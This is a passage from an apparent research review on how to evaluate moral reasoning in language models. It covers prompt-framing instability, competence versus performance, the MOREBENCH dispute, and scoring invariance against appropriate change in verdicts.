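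Another objection is that instability is concentrated in close cases, where a model has little preference to express. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites seemingly contrary evidence from Shaw and colleagues that irrelevant emotional context shifted judgements by more than 30% even in scenarios with little ambiguity. But the largest shift of this kind that Shaw and colleagues found was in a very small model, so the finding is weak evidence about large ones. The objection also becomes circular if researchers identify close cases by looking for changed answers, so they need a separate measure of closeness, such as the ratings that Huang collected.

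The answer format may instead be at fault. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected models' answers to a values questionnaire, while their decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable. Language models wrote the five versions and were instructed to make them clear, so the result may not extend to the untidy prompts that people write. Huang likewise found that a model's strong tendency to answer "no" could disappear when it answered with letters. These results are evidence against the claim that models have no values, but they support the weaker conclusion that some studies failed to measure them. Knowing that a model's view is stable in free text is also of little help to an engineer whose software accepts only "yes" or "no".

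Newer models seem to be steadier, at least on some tasks. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens in a game and an even chance of winning 20 tokens or none. By varying the certain amount from 5 to 15, they estimated the point at which each model was indifferent between the two. They then changed the order of the options, the response format and the wording, including 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 additions that should not have mattered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the point of indifference barely moved. For Claude Opus 5, it moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 when the certain amounts appeared together instead of separately. (The paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure instability.)

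Across fifteen OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, later and larger models were generally more stable. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) states that more advanced models are not necessarily more stable, but the research it cites for this is from 2024 and 2025, so the two claims may describe different generations of models.

Unlike most moral dilemmas, though, the gamble has a simple solution. It is worth 10 tokens on average, so a model that compares this with the certain amount will choose consistently however the researcher words the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute much of the newer models' stability to this kind of calculation. They also found that many leading models still treated choices as arithmetic when the scenario included legal limits or moral duties. Opus 5's choices were less stable but reflected such details more. A model can therefore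 pass invariance tests by ignoring facts that should change its answer.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Even a stable answer that matches the human one may show moral performance without moral competence, because it may not rest on morally relevant considerations. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) addresses this problem. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, does not think that current systems have moral competence, but allows that future ones might (UAB Reporter, 2026).

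According to this account, the article identifies several obstacles to testing for competence and proposes a response to each. Models have probably seen the standard dilemmas and published commentary on them, so researchers need unfamiliar questions, such as one in the article about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models can also give different or even opposite answers when the format changes, so researchers should repeat each scenario in several wordings and formats.

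A further test changes the facts of a question and checks whether the model's answer changes with the morally relevant facts but not with the others. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but most people would excuse it when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. Researchers would write each question so that they can substitute many details of both kinds.

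If reversing the options reliably reverses a model's verdict, their order determined that verdict, so moral considerations alone cannot have produced it, even if the model has a clear stance on other dilemmas. Passing the tests would be strong evidence of competence, though not proof, because a model could learn which details usually change people's verdicts without treating them as reasons.

Moral norms also differ between cultures, and better question design cannot remove that difficulty. The article suggests that the field may eventually need an international effort to develop culture-specific tests. A model could then give the same answers everywhere and pass in one place but fail in another.

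### Why matching verdicts on prepared scenarios is too weak a test

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to arithmetic problems. A system that predicted the answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and its success would not mean that it understood arithmetic.

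They also object that researchers pick out much of what is morally relevant when they write a scenario. A typical dilemma leaves out details such as the weather and the furniture, so whatever remains is probably relevant. It also uses words such as "steal" or "lie" and ends by asking for a choice. In life, people first have to notice what matters, an ability that Kilov and colleagues call moral sensitivity.

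Two experiments covered six models from 2024 and 2025. The first used 12 published scenarios. For each, models and members of the public listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified missing information. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying relevant features.

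The second experiment used 12 new scenarios containing irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. Three models now did worse than the public at identifying what mattered. The fitted results imply that judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment, but 41% in the second. The other three models did about as well as the public.

Kilov and colleagues suggest that ordinary tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning. The direction of the result supports this, but the new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, and most of the judges were from Britain rather than North America. Giving the same judges each new scenario with and without the irrelevant details would isolate their effect. Professional philosophers in the second experiment scored no better than the public. They may have no special skill at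 these tasks, or the judges may have failed to recognise their skill, in which case the judges' view of the models is also less informative.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. They found that 52 scored models against a reference answer, such as the judgement of paid online workers, while 28 measured consistency. By their assessment, only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to pick out what mattered. None tested whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

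Snoswell and colleagues argue that most complex moral questions have no single correct answer to match, because reasonable people disagree about them. Taking the majority view does not solve this, since a majority can be inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose three people rank three wrongs from worst to least bad as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three judge A worse than B, two judge B worse than C, and two judge C worse than A, so a model that always matched the majority would have no coherent ranking.

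They would instead expect a model to be reasonable in four respects. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should support them with adequate reasons, it should treat morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. A model could meet this standard while disagreeing with most people on a disputed dilemma, but not if reordering the options changed its verdict.

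### Scoring consistency and certainty

In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) also want to move away from agreement as the main target. After reviewing 45 datasets, they object to treating human answers as moral truth, because a survey can establish what people believe but not whether they are right. They propose measuring two forms of consistency and two forms of certainty.

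| Measure | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | The model gives the same judgement when a scenario is paraphrased |
| Logical consistency | The model's judgement follows from a moral theory or rule it has been told to apply |
| Theoretical certainty | The model is more certain where moral theories agree |
| Empirical certainty | The model is more certain where people agree |

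A model could achieve perfect semantic consistency by calling every action wrong. Logical consistency is harder to achieve this way because the right answer changes with the instructions. A model told to maximise welfare should sometimes approve a lie that it rejects when told never to deceive anyone. But this tests whether a model can apply a theory, which it could do equally well with theories whose conclusions it would otherwise reject.

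A model's certainty is useful only when compared with the difficulty of the question. A model should not score well for being certain about a dilemma that divides both philosophers and the public. The empirical version brings human agreement back into the score, but uses it to measure how contested a question is rather than which answer is correct. Clausen and colleagues accept that human data may sometimes be the practical choice, provided the sample represents the people concerned.

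A study by Bonagiri and colleagues suggests that a model's accuracy on moral questions is a poor guide to its consistency, so researchers who care about both have to measure both.

### A reply to the pessimistic findings

Some researchers have begun to score the reasoning behind models' answers. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote roughly 23,000 criteria for good reasoning in 1,000 scenarios. A language model then checked which criteria each answer met. *MOREBENCH* concluded that even the leading models lacked important abilities in moral reasoning.

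Zhu and Lazar reply that the comparison was unfair because the experts had written checklists of what an answer should contain, while the models had written open-ended analyses, which seldom mention every consideration their author could think of. They therefore asked models to write checklists too. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of the content of the experts' checklists, compared with 71% for its analyses. Lazar also co-wrote the two more sceptical papers on prepared scenarios.

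They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general enough for most good answers to meet. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100.

Both results need some caution. The checklists from Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, so listing standard considerations is probably much easier than reasoning well with them. More general criteria are also easier to meet, so a rise in scores does not by itself show that the original criteria were too strict.

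Zhu and Lazar note that without human scores for the analysis task, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a person's. *MOREBENCH* does include a small human comparison, in which experts wrote high-quality analyses of 30 scenarios in about 500 words each, with two groups arguing for opposite conclusions. The same scoring formula gave the groups averages of 0.53 and 0.55. If these are on the same scale as the models' scores, they are 53 and 55 out of 100, below all 13 models in Zhu and Lazar's analysis. The limited length probably lowered the experts' scores, since longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. Even so, this comparison arguably supports Zhu and Lazar's optimism better than the rewritten criteria do.

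Zhu and Lazar's reply challenges the claim that models cannot reason morally, but it does not address instability. Their standard is good coverage of the relevant considerations. It does not require a model's answers to stay the same when irrelevant details change, or to change when relevant ones do. A model can list every relevant consideration and still choose whichever option comes first. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on their test and still fail to resist irrelevant framing or to notice what matters in a messier situation.

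### Invariance, appropriate change, or both

These invented results show why a study's choice of standard matters. Four models judge a set of dilemmas, then judge them again after an irrelevant edit and after a relevant edit that nearly all readers agree should reverse the verdict.

| Model | Verdicts changed by irrelevant edits | Verdicts changed by relevant edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
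| Calls everything wrong | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reacts to almost any edit | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Follows the relevant facts | 5% | 90% | 85 |

Testing only for invariance would rank the first model highest, while testing only for appropriate change would not distinguish the last two and would give the coin half the maximum score. The difference between the two rates identifies the model whose verdicts follow the relevant facts, and gives the first two no credit.

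A researcher who only wants to know whether a reported preference depends on the prompt can test for invariance alone. Anyone who claims that a model judges for moral reasons also needs to test whether its verdicts change as they should when morally relevant facts change. This second test is harder to build, because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and how the verdict should change. Where moral traditions disagree about that, a researcher can restrict the test to edits the traditions agree on, or report a separate result for each tradition.
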